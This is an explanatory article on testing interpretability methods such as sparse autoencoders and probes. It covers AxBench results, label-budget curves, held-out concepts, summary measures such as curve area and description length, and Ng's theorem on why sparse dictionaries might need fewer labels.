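# Label-budget curves and held-out concepts as tests of interpretability methods

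## The problem the two protocols are meant to solve

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that examines the numbers a neural network computes internally to learn how it arrives at its outputs. Much of this work concerns concepts, which are properties of a text, such as "mentions baseball", that a method must detect in a model's internal activity or induce through it. Researchers often score interpretability methods on a list of concepts, and ordinary supervised learning, which fits a classifier to examples that people have already labeled, tends to win. Two changes to the test may show what this comparison misses. One limits the number of labeled examples and plots performance against that number. The other requires researchers to settle on their method before they learn the test concepts.

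### Activations, probes and dictionaries

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer of Qwen3.5-9B that computes 4,096 numbers per token. The whole vector carries a lot of information about the text, but a single number in it rarely represents a single concept.

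The simplest way to find baseball in those vectors is to use labels, which record whether each example shows the concept. A researcher runs the model on labeled texts, saves the activations, and fits a classifier, usually logistic regression, to tell the positive examples from the negative ones. This classifier is called a dense probe because it uses every entry of the activation vector $h$. It computes $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ holds a weight for each entry, and a higher value means that baseball is more likely.

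Difference-in-means is cruder. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples, subtracts the average for the negative examples, and uses the resulting direction in place of fitted weights:

$$w = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

Both methods score each token. One way to score a whole text is to use its highest token score.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on a model's activations on unlabeled text. Its encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from $z$.

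$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ toward $h$ while keeping nearly all of $z$ at zero. In the SAEs of Wang and colleagues, $z$ has 65,536 entries, of which about 128 are active at a time. Each entry is a latent with its own direction in the decoder, so together the latents form a dictionary of directions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) motivate this design in *Position* by noting that a large body of text covers many concepts, but any one sentence covers only a few. When few entries are active at a time, each has a fair chance of matching a single concept, and often it does. In early experiments on a small model, researchers found latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers.

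Latents come without names. Researchers usually name one by showing a second language model some texts on which the latent is strongly active and some on which it is not, then asking what the first group has in common. The answer becomes the latent's automatic description. Someone who wants a baseball detector can then search the descriptions for baseball and use the matching latent, without labeling any texts.

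All these kinds of directions can also be used for steering, which means changing the activations while the model writes so that a concept appears in the output. To steer with a difference-in-means direction, researchers add a multiple of it to the activation vector. For SAEs, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) follow a common method in *Steering LLMs?*. They encode the activations, set the chosen latent to a fixed value, decode, and add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that the edit changes only that latent's contribution. If steering toward baseball works, the model answers a request for a poem with a poem about baseball. Asking for a poem about baseball can produce the same result, and this kind of prompting is a standard baseline.

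### What AxBench measured

In January 2025 Wu and colleagues released AxBench, a benchmark that compares these methods on Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. It has 500 concepts. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) gives "references to debugging processes and tools" and "biographical information about a person" as examples. Each concept comes with 144 labeled training texts, all short and machine-written, of which 72 contain the concept and 72 do not. Another 36 of each form the test set. AxBench also tests steering. A language model grades each steered text from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The text's score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

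The measure for detection is ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect detector gets 1.0 and guessing gets 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so no cutoff is needed. For example, 36 positive and 36 negative test texts form 1,296 positive-negative pairs, and the ROC AUC is the share of those pairs that the detector puts in the right order.

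These are the averages for five of the methods:

| Method | What the 144 labels do | Mean ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Set the direction | 0.942 |
| Dense probe | Fit every weight | 0.940 |
| Prompted language model | Nothing | 0.929 |
| SAE latent, picked with labels (SAE-A) | Pick one latent | 0.917 |
| SAE latent, picked by its description | Nothing | 0.695 |

For an average concept, difference-in-means gets about 75 of the 1,296 pairs wrong, while the SAE latent picked by its description gets about 395 wrong. Taken alone, that comparison looks terrible for SAEs. It and similar findings from other groups helped lower opinion of them.

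The two SAE rows use the same dictionary but select the latent differently. Wu and colleagues got the 0.695 by taking the latent whose automatic description matched the concept. They got the 0.917 without using the descriptions, through a procedure they call SAE-A. They computed the ROC AUC of every latent on the 144 training texts and kept the latent with the highest score.

A score as low as 0.695 might mean that the dictionary has no good latent for most of these concepts, or that good latents exist but the descriptions fail to point to them. The SAE-A result supports the second explanation quite strongly. The SAE's latents trail difference-in-means by 0.247 when they are picked by description, but by only 0.025 when they are picked with labels. Labels therefore close about nine tenths of the gap without changing the latents. The descriptions were a poor guide to the dictionary, even though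 AxBench draws its concept list from such descriptions. The best of some 16,000 latents on 144 texts will usually look better than it really is, but luck explains little of SAE-A's 0.917 because that score comes from separate test texts.

A high score on this task may well measure how much use a method makes of labels more than any insight it gives into the model.

Rumbelow provides further evidence for that reading, showing that a rough dictionary does nearly as well as a refined one when labels are used to choose from it. The results come from one layer of the smaller Gemma model, so the figures differ a little from the averages above. Exemplar Partitioning is a simple clustering method that uses no labels. It groups each activation in a stream with the nearest earlier example, or starts a new group if nothing is close enough. Rumbelow then uses the 144 labels to pick one group per concept,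 exactly as in SAE-A. The best version, with 5,796 groups, reaches 0.937, against 0.911 for SAE-A and 0.946 for both the dense probe and difference-in-means. Even a dictionary of just 226 groups reaches 0.889, whereas the SAE latent matched to the concept's description reaches 0.755 in this setting.

The same comparison includes a supervised bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts and no activations. It scores 0.931, higher than both SAE-A and the prompted language model (0.921). A method trained on labels can evidently do very well at AxBench detection without access to the model's internals.

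Two methods that use only the positive examples do much worse. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the examples vary most, scores 0.712, and a related method called LAT scores 0.809. The lack of negative examples is an obvious possible cause, but these methods also differ from a probe in what they are designed to find, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the negatives.

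Labels also appear to help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE latents to the tags that users of Stack Exchange forums put on their posts, such as "baseball", instead of descriptions from a language model. Latents picked this way steered nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Some of the improvement probably has other sources. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each latent separately, whereas Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. They also kept only the 50 best matches between a tag and a latent, so they tested concepts the dictionary happened to capture well. AxBench doesn't allow this selection because its list of concepts is fixed.

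The pattern also appears outside language. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. They measured detection by F1, which is high only when a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. A dense probe detected helices (coiled stretches of a protein) with an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single SAE latent. For strands, which are flatter stretches, the dense probe scored 0.82 and the best latent 0.51. But a probe trained on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the dense probe's performance. Most of the information was therefore still in the dictionary, though no single latent held enough of it, and the probe needed labels to combine the latents.

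### How much the labels explain

None of this should be very surprising. A dense probe learns from labels and an SAE does not, so one would expect the probe to do better on examples like those it trained on, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Google DeepMind's interpretability team point out in a report on their own experiments. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that researchers should compare SAE-based classifiers with supervised probes that get the same information.

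Unequal access to labels does not always explain why SAEs do worse than dense probes, however. Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, using the same 4,000 or so labelled examples for dense probes, which use the full activation vector, and SAE probes, which use a small set of latents. They then tested both on new kinds of disguised request. The dense probes were still nearly perfect. An SAE probe with a single latent could not fit the training examples, and one with about 20 latents fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new requests. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost relevant information. The team cited this result, among several others, when it decided to give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. But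 4,000 labels is a lot, and the experiment does not show how the probes would have compared with only ten.

Researchers also disagree about what it shows when an SAE loses to a dense probe. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that a probe is not an interpretability method if nobody examines the direction it finds, because using only its predictions is ordinary classification. On this view, a probe's win mostly shows that the task did not require interpretability, and even a perfect SAE might not have won. The DeepMind side replied that people do want to detect harmful intent, so if probes can do it and SAEs cannot, that still counts against SAEs. Both points seem right. The result is a good reason to use probes for detecting harmful intent, but a weaker reason to think that SAEs reveal nothing about models.

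Winning would not settle that question either, because a useful predictor "need not identify a variable the source model uses", as Lamsiyah and colleagues write. The bag-of-words classifier is an extreme case, since it predicts well but contains no information about Gemma.

Peng and colleagues observe that in tasks like AxBench's, the concept is an input, which someone names and the method must act on. They think SAEs are better suited to tasks where the concept is the output, such as finding what distinguishes the news headlines that people click on from the ones they ignore. A dense probe helps little with these tasks, since nobody can label examples of a concept that nobody has thought of yet. Wu and colleagues themselves note that their supervised methods need concepts known in advance.

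### Two repairs to the test

The protocols that follow from these complaints are more conservative. They still test methods on detecting or inducing a named concept, but under different conditions.

One solution is to set a label budget, which is the total number of labeled examples of a test concept that a method may use for fitting, selection and tuning combined. Plotting test performance against the budget gives a label-budget curve. This should show sample efficiency, the ability to reach a given performance with fewer labels. All the supervised results in the table above use a single budget of 144 labels, and the ranking might be quite different at 4 or 16.

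The other fix is for the experimenter to hide the held-out concepts until researchers have frozen their method, fixing every choice in it or at least the rule for making that choice. Because these concepts play no part in building, training or tuning the method, the test should show whether it generalizes, meaning that it works on new concepts without anyone redesigning or retraining it for each one.

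Sample efficiency and generality seem like natural strengths of a dictionary that researchers build once, without labels, and then consult for any concept. But testing for these strengths helps interpretability methods only if their rivals lack them, which is far from obvious. Difference-in-means needs only two averages, which might already be serviceable after a handful of examples. Its recipe is also the same for baseball as for any other concept, and a researcher can write it down before seeing any of them. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary supervised learners lack sample efficiency and generality, or whether the usual test has just never measured either.

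## How a label-budget curve is built and read

A label-budget curve is a stricter form of the learning curve, which machine learning researchers have long used to plot test performance against the number of training examples. It is stricter because it also counts the labels used for selection and tuning. If dictionaries such as SAEs need fewer labels than ordinary supervised learners, their curves should be higher at the left end, where labels are fewest.

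### Building the curve

The experimenter first chooses the label budgets, usually making each one a fixed multiple of the last, such as 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. These are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. This spacing makes sense because four extra labels can greatly change a classifier trained on four, but will hardly affect one trained on a thousand.

The next step is to draw the labeled examples for each budget. It is best to nest them, so that the 16 examples at the second budget include the 4 from the first:

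$$S_4 \subset S_{16} \subset S_{64} \subset S_{256} \subset S_{1024}$$

*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of learning curves from 265 datasets, uses nested training sets, in which each larger one contains the smaller ones. This resembles how a person would keep labeling until the detector is good enough. Any change from one budget to the next then comes from the added examples, not from a completely new draw. The drawback is that four unrepresentative texts at the start stay in every larger subset, so they can lower several points of the curve together.

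Very small subsets also need examples of both classes, because many classifiers cannot learn from a single class. If half the texts mention baseball and the experimenter picks four at random, all four will belong to the same class one time in eight. Yan and colleagues did not balance their subsets, so some of their curves have missing values. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review by Tom Viering and Marco Loog, notes that researchers often make the curve less noisy by using stratified subsets, which keep the class proportions fixed.

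Even with balanced classes, the result depends heavily on which four texts the experimenter draws. The experimenter should therefore repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, each giving its own series of nested subsets, and average the results. Every method should receive the same subsets for a given seed, since otherwise one method may win because it got better examples.

Tuning must also stay within the label budget, and using a separate labeled validation set would exceed it. A logistic regression probe, for example, has a regularization setting that controls how strongly fitting pulls the weights toward zero. Viering and Loog recommend ideally choosing such settings by cross-validation within each training set. With 16 labels, that could mean fitting on 12, checking on the other 4, and rotating until every example has been used for checking. The final fit then uses all 16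 labels and the best setting. With only 4 labels, there is almost nothing to tune on, so a default chosen in advance is probably better.

The experimenter then scores every method, at every budget and seed, on one fixed test set that played no part in any of these choices. The size of the test set limits how small a difference the curve can show. For a detector with a true accuracy of 0.80, the standard error from the choice of test texts is about 0.047 with 72 texts, the number AxBench has for each concept, and about 0.009 with 2,048. The test set must also share no texts with the training data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares probes on two SAE designs, removed overlapping texts from its test set.

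The last step is to plot the curves, along with the differences between methods. If $a_s^A(n)$ is the score of method A with $n$ labels under seed $s$, its paired difference from method B is

$$d_s(n) = a_s^A(n) - a_s^B(n)$$

Because both methods learned from the same examples, an unlucky draw tends to hurt both of them, and the subtraction cancels much of that shared bad luck. With $R$ seeds, an interval for the average difference is

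$$\bar{d}(n) \pm t\,\frac{\text{sd}(d_s(n))}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where sd is the standard deviation across seeds and $t$ is 2.78 for a 95% interval with five seeds.

This interval covers only the variation from randomly drawing the labeled examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* accounts for other sources of chance by resampling the test examples to get 95% intervals for paired differences and by averaging over five separately trained SAEs of each design. Generalizing to other concepts would require resampling the concepts too, because a method can be reliably better on the twenty concepts in a test and no better on another twenty.

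### A worked case from chunk-level SAEs

The classification experiment by Wang and colleagues follows most of this procedure. They tested whether an SAE finds more meaningful features when it encodes a passage instead of a single token. Two of their five SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, encode tokens one at a time. The other three encode the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk reconstructs that average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average for the neighboring chunk of the same document, and Joint-Chunk does both. Neighboring passages often share a subject but not their wording, so Cross-Chunk's training should reward latents that track the subject.

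The task was to sort papers from the preprint server arXiv into eight fields, such as economics and mathematics. Wang and colleagues fitted logistic regression to each SAE's full set of 65,536 latents, unlike the DeepMind experiment, which used small SAE probes. They used 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 256 labeled documents per field, for total budgets of 8 to 2,048 labels. They repeated each budget with five seeds, gave every SAE the same labeled subsets, and tested on 256 documents per field. They plotted each SAE's accuracy and its difference from BatchTopK's accuracy within the same seed.

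They summarized each curve by its area, using the trapezoid rule. Let $b_j$ be the $j$-th budget, $x_j = \log_2 b_j$ its position on the axis, and $a_j$ the accuracy there. The rule joins neighboring points with straight lines and finds the average height of the result:

$$\text{curve area} = \frac{1}{x_7 - x_1}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\frac{a_j + a_{j+1}}{2}\,(x_{j+1}-x_j)$$

Wang and colleagues call this quantity "low-label AUC", but it is unrelated to ROC AUC. Here $x$ runs from 0 to 8, and counting total labels instead of labels per class would shift the curve sideways without changing its area. The budgets double up to 16 per class and then quadruple, and this uneven spacing gives the later points more weight. Accuracy at 64 documents per class accounts for a quarter of the area, compared with a sixteenth for accuracy at 1 per class. More than half of the low-label AUC comes from budgets of at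 least 128 labels in total.

Cross-Chunk had the largest curve area of the five. It also did best on papers first submitted in 2023 or later, with an accuracy of 82.9%. Learning to predict a neighboring passage thus seems to produce a dictionary that lets a classifier learn to identify a paper's field from relatively few labels.

This experiment did not include a dense probe, so the curves show how the five SAEs compare with one another but not whether any of them would beat ordinary logistic regression on the original activations. That is a significant gap, especially since the comparison would have taken little extra work. The chunk-level SAEs take the average activation as their input, so Wang and colleagues already had the data a dense probe needs. They used the original activations as a baseline in a different experiment, on finding passages from the same document. *Massive Activations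 Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares dense probes with SAE probes that use 1, 20 or 100 latents, but it has only one training set per task, with up to 2,000 examples per class, and no curve. A sparse-probing study of 113 datasets offers a much broader comparison.

The bands around Wang and colleagues' curves show one standard error. With five seeds, a 95% interval would be nearly three times as wide. The seeds change only the labeled documents, so the bands don't show how much retraining the SAEs would change the results.

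Wang and colleagues also chose to use the same regularization setting for every SAE at every budget. This has the advantage that it needs no labels for tuning, but the setting's effect depends on how large the input values are. The inputs are latents averaged over many tokens for the token-level SAEs, and latents computed from a single average for the chunk-level SAEs. One setting may suit some SAEs better than others, and a good setting for 8 labels may be a poor one for 2,048.

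### Reducing the curve to a number

If one method's curve is higher everywhere, nearly any summary will name it the winner. The trouble starts when curves cross. Suppose that two invented methods have these scores, where 0.50 is guessing:

| Labels | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Method B | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

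A starts well and soon levels off, while B starts badly and keeps improving. A single well-chosen latent might produce a curve like A's, and a classifier with thousands of weights to fit might produce one like B's.

The simplest summary is the score at a fixed budget, $a(n)$. A leads at 4 and 16 labels, and B leads from 64 on. AxBench compares methods this way at 144 labels, and a comparison at that budget alone would not show A's early lead.

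Someone who needs a detector of a certain quality may prefer to ask how many labels it takes to reach a target score $\tau$:

$$n(\tau) = \min\{n : a(n) \ge \tau\}$$

When the target score falls between the scores at two measured budgets, a straight line between those points on the logarithmic axis gives an estimate of the labels needed. A reaches 0.75 with about 13 labels and B with 24, but for 0.80 B needs about 49 and A needs 64. The curves cross at about 40 labels, where both methods score roughly 0.787, so A needs fewer labels for targets below that score and B needs fewer for targets above it. For a target of 0.85, B needs about 128 labels. A does not reach 0.85 with 1,024 labels, the largest budget measured, so its entry should be "more than 1,024".

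This summary works best when the score keeps rising with more labels, which it does not always do. Yan and colleagues found that about 14% of their curves either got worse at some point or broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns. For logistic regression the figure was 5.3%, just above the 5% false-alarm rate their tests allow. For the nearest-centroid classifier, which uses the same direction as difference-in-means when there are two classes, it was 7.9%, rising to 21.5% under one way of rescaling the inputs.

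Linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference-in-means direction for how the inputs vary together, produced ill-behaved curves in 37.7% of cases. Its error tends to peak when the number of examples is close to the number of inputs, which would be around 4,096 labels for the activations that Wang and colleagues used. Yan and colleagues worked with tabular data, not activations, so these rates may not carry over. But any curve that dips can cross the target more than once, so the experimenter needs a rule for choosing the budget, such as taking the first one after which the score stays above the target.

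The area under the curve uses all the points, and B wins narrowly on it, with 0.793 against 0.786. But the result depends on where the axis ends and how it is scaled. If the experimenter had stopped at 256 labels, A would have won by 0.773 to 0.760. On a linear axis, three quarters of the length lies between 256 and 1,024 labels, so B's lead grows from 0.006 to 0.055.

One other summary divides the score with few labels by the score with many:

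$$r = \frac{a(n_{\text{few}})}{a(n_{\text{many}})}$$

The ratio comes from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), a large study of an idea close to the one behind SAEs. In a disentangled representation, each entry is supposed to track one factor of an image, such as an object's shape. Many researchers expected classifiers using such representations to need fewer training examples. To test this, the study divided a classifier's accuracy after training on 100 examples by its accuracy after training on 10,000. More disentangled representations did not reliably have higher ratios.

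The ratio is a flawed way to rank methods because a method can get a high ratio by failing to improve with more labels. A's ratio is 0.70/0.83, or 0.84, and B's is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67, but a guesser who scores 0.50 at every budget gets a perfect 1. This also happens with real models. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later version of the same study, attributes some of its high ratios to models that perform so poorly that extra examples barely help them. Subtracting 0.50 from both scores before dividing doesn't solve the problem, because a method that scores 0.51 at every budget would still get a 1.

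The table below compares all three on each summary:

| Summary | A | B | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 16 labels | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Score at 256 labels | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Labels to reach 0.75 | 13 | 24 | Never |
| Labels to reach 0.80 | 64 | 49 | Never |
| Curve area, 4 to 1,024 labels | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Curve area, 4 to 256 labels | 0.773 | 0.760 | 0.500 |
| Ratio of 4-label to 1,024-label score | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

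### Earlier measures in bits

Before SAEs became popular, researchers who probed language models tried to measure how easily a classifier learns, using ideas from data compression. They worried that probes were too powerful, because a probe with enough training data can memorize almost any labeling, so high accuracy may reveal little about the activations.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed to measure the online code length. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a set of texts, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the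 probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, that label costs Alice only 0.15 bits. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, the cost is 3.3 bits. The total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $m$ is the number of blocks, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on those labels. If the probe learns quickly, the later blocks take few bits to encode, so a short code means that the labels are easy to learn from the activations.

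Voita and Titov tried this on part-of-speech tagging, where the probe must classify each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They also used a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so the probe can only memorize the tags. On the lowest layer of the language model ELMo, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). But the code for the random tags was much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173, because the probe needed far more data to learn them.

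Online code length is closely related to the area under a learning curve, but it sums losses instead of averaging scores, and it uses a linear label axis. This makes it a poor guide to how methods perform with few labels. Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1% of about 950,000 labeled words, or about 950 labels, and is encoded at the same fixed rate for every probe. Differences between methods below 950 labels therefore don't affect the result. The final block held half of all the labels. The measure also requires probabilities, and neither a difference-in-means score nor a latent's activation is a probability.

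Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raised a different objection in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, that the winner can depend on how much data the experimenter has. They trained classifiers to recognize handwritten digits from three representations of the images. With 60 labels, an autoencoder trained on the digits gave the best representation, with a loss of 0.70, compared with 0.88 for a network trained on photographs and 1.54 for the raw pixels. With 31,936 labels, the autoencoder was the worst of the three, with a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the photograph network and 0.10 for the pixels. Ranked by code length, the autoencoder was also best with 60 labels and the photograph network with 31,936.

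Their solution was to fix a target loss $\varepsilon$ and add up only the loss above it. The result is the surplus description length:

$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\bigl(0,\ L(i) - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

where $L(i)$ is the expected loss after training on $i$ labels. Once the classifier reaches the target, further data adds nothing to the sum. They also proposed counting the labels needed to reach the target, which is $n(\tau)$ with loss in place of score. For a target loss of 0.1, the photograph network needed 3,395 labels and the pixels needed all 31,936. The autoencoder did not get there. With only 60 labels available, both measures give lower bounds for all three representations and no winner, which is surely the right answer when none of them has come close to the target.

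More recent work has adapted these measures to other purposes. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits the online code length into the loss that the final model would still have and the excess that built up before the model converged. The excess serves as an estimate of how complex the final model is. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use a similar quantity to study whether fine-tuning draws out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. They replace the target loss with the loss $L_{\text{test}}$ that the trained model actually achieves on test data:

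$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it. This is easier to compute, because nobody has to know the best achievable loss. But it measures how much a model has absorbed from its training data, and a low value is not a sign of a good method. A guesser who never improves has an excess of zero, much as it gets a perfect score on the few-to-many ratio. Under surplus description length, the same guesser's total would grow without limit for any target better than guessing.

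### Fixing the summary in advance

With curves like those of A and B, a researcher who has seen the results can make either method win by choosing the summary, target or range of budgets. They may do this unintentionally, since every option in the table can sound reasonable on its own. Researchers should therefore make all these choices before running the methods.

The area under the curve can also be misleading, although *Learning active learning at the crossroads* (2020) describes it as the de facto standard in active learning, the field in which a method chooses which examples people should label. *On the Evaluation Criterions for the Active Learning Processes* (2011) is an account by entrants in an active learning contest that ranked submissions by this area. The entrants could choose the budgets at which they submitted predictions, and they found that they could beat the winning area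 on one dataset by submitting at just two, the starting point and a single large random sample. The trapezoid rule filled in a straight line between them. In another case, they uploaded the wrong file for one early budget, and replacing that value with the average of its neighbors would have raised the area from 0.652 to 0.684. Fixing the budgets for everyone prevents the first problem, and reporting the individual points makes the second easy to spot.

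Whitney and colleagues recommend that a benchmark specify the dataset, the target and the learning algorithm. For a practical detector, the target should come from its intended use. A monitor that only picks out texts for people to review might be good enough at 0.75, which would favor A, while one that acts without review might need 0.85, which only B can reach. Research often has no such requirement. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data with all the available labels and using its loss as the target, which guarantees that the target is achievable. For concept detection, the closest equivalent would be the score of a dense probe trained with every available label. But a dense probe tends to do best with plenty of labels, so the target would be high, and a method like A that learns quickly but levels off early might never reach it. It would be fairer to name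 both a low and a high target in advance and report the labels needed for each.

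## Why a dictionary of features might need fewer labels

If a dictionary already has a baseball latent, labels are needed only to identify which latent it is. Under the right conditions, this provably takes far fewer labels than fitting the thousands of weights in a dense probe.

### Ng's theorem

The classic result comes from Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, who compared two ways to regularize logistic regression when most of the inputs are irrelevant. Both choose the weights $\theta$ that maximize

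$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta) - \alpha R(\theta)$$

where $m$ is the number of labeled examples and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty $R$. In L1 regularization, $R$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which tends to push most of them to exactly zero. In L2 regularization, $R$ is the sum of their squares, which shrinks all the weights but rarely removes any.

Suppose that only a few of the $n$ inputs matter. Ng proved that a classifier trained with L1 regularization can do nearly as well as the best classifier that uses only a few inputs, with a number of examples that grows with $\log n$. Going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles $\log n$.

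L2 regularization has no such guarantee, because it makes logistic regression rotation-invariant. Let $L[S](x)$ be the prediction for $x$ after training on the set $S$, and let $M$ be any rotation. A learner is rotation-invariant if

$$L[S](x) = L[MS](Mx)$$

so that rotating every input, in training and testing alike, leaves the predictions unchanged. Support vector machines with the usual kernels and ordinary neural networks also have this property. So does difference-in-means, since the two averages rotate along with the data and every score stays the same. L1 regularization breaks it, because a rotation changes the sum of the absolute weights. Picking a single latent, as SAE-A does, breaks it too.

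Ng's second theorem states that for every rotation-invariant learner, there is a problem where a single input determines the label but the learner still needs a number of examples proportional to $n$. The proof starts with a linear classification problem in $n$ dimensions that is known to require that many examples. Ng rotates this problem until its relevant direction lies along the first axis. Only the first input now matters, but a rotation-invariant learner needs just as many examples as before.

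In Ng's simulations with 100 examples and one relevant input, L1 regularization kept the error very low even with 1,000 inputs in total. With L2 regularization, the error rose rapidly toward 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, as the number of inputs grew.

Baseball rarely corresponds to a single entry of the activation vector, so switching a dense probe from L2 to L1 regularization would probably not help much. A dictionary, which is learned without labels, is supposed to supply new inputs, one of which corresponds to baseball. A learner that favors a few inputs might then need fewer labels.

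Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that both parts are necessary. They simulated 100 correlated features, five of which determined the quantity to predict, and gave regression models either the features themselves or a random rotation of them, which contains the same information. With 25 examples, L1 regression on the true features explained more than half of the variance, while the other combinations explained almost none. It reached its best performance with 50 examples, while L1 regression on the rotated features needed 150. L2 regression did equally well on both versions. The advantage of L1 regression on the true features shrank when 80 of the 100 features mattered and disappeared when examples were plentiful.

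This is close to a label-budget curve for a perfect dictionary, and it's encouraging. But unlike a typical SAE, this dictionary has only as many features as dimensions.

Ng's lower bound is also a worst case, built from one specially chosen distribution of inputs, but later work suggests that the disadvantage is more general. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) extends it to training sets with more examples than inputs, if the labels are noisy. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for logistic regression. With $d$ inputs, $s$ of them relevant, and $n$ examples, any rotation-invariant learner has an excess loss of at least the order of $(d-1)/n$, while a simple alternative achieves the order of $s \log d / n$. With 4,096 inputs, one of them relevant, $d-1$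 is 4,095 and $s \log d$ is about 8, although the constants left out of these expressions could change the ratio between the losses a lot.

The proof assumes that the inputs vary equally in every direction, but activations do not. It also requires more examples than input dimensions, so for a dense probe it applies to budgets of thousands of labels, not to budgets of 4 or 16.

### Counting the candidates

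A simple count shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose that a dictionary has $N$ latents, one of which is active on exactly the texts that mention baseball. Each of the others agrees with each label only by chance, like a coin flip. After $n$ labels, the average number of wrong latents that still match every label is

$$\frac{N-1}{2^n}$$

Each extra label eliminates about half of the remaining wrong latents. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 14 labels leave about one false match, and 20 leave 0.016 on average. In a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents, 20 labels leave about one, and 27 leave about 0.008. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested dictionaries ranging from roughly the first size to the second on the language model Gemma-2-9B. The larger dictionary has 64 times as many latents but needs only six or seven more labels.

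If the experimenter picks at random among the latents that match every label, the count also gives a label-budget curve. A wrong latent has a test accuracy of 0.50 and the right one has 1.00:

| Labels | False matches, 16,384 latents | Accuracy | False matches, 1,048,576 latents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 65,536 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.51 | 4,096 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.62 | 256 | 0.50 |
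| 16 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 27 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 1.00 |

Four labels could be useless even if the dictionary contains a perfect latent. The label-budget curve stays flat at first, rises steeply over a handful of labels, and then levels off.

The coin flip is a pessimistic assumption, though. Most latents are inactive on most texts, and each positive example rules out every latent that is inactive on it. If half the labels are positive and a latent is active on a fraction $p$ of texts regardless of their subject, it matches all $n$ labels with probability $(p(1-p))^{n/2}$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. For latents active on one text in twenty, 8 labels would leave 0.08 false matches on average among 16,384 latents, instead of 64 under the coin-flip assumption. Irrelevant latents are thus a fairly minor problem, but latents related to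 the concept are harder to rule out.

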